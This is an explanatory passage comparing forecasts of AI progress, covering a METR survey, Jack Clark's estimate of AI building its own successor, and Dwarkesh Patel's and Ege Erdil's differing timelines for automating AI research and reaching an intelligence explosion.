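Forecasts of AI progress are hard to compare because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. A simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. None of these events would guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement could be harder to make than the last, even in a fully automated laboratory.

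In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

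Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because programs can often grade the attempts, whereas testing a new way of training a large model may require an expensive run. Patel's inference is strongest for parts of AI research that give quick, measurable results, such as making code run faster, and weaker when extended to expertise in every field.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He could accept Patel's forecast about AI researchers and still doubt that an explosion would follow. But his median estimate for full automation was 2040, about ten years later than Patel's date for AI matching people at everything.
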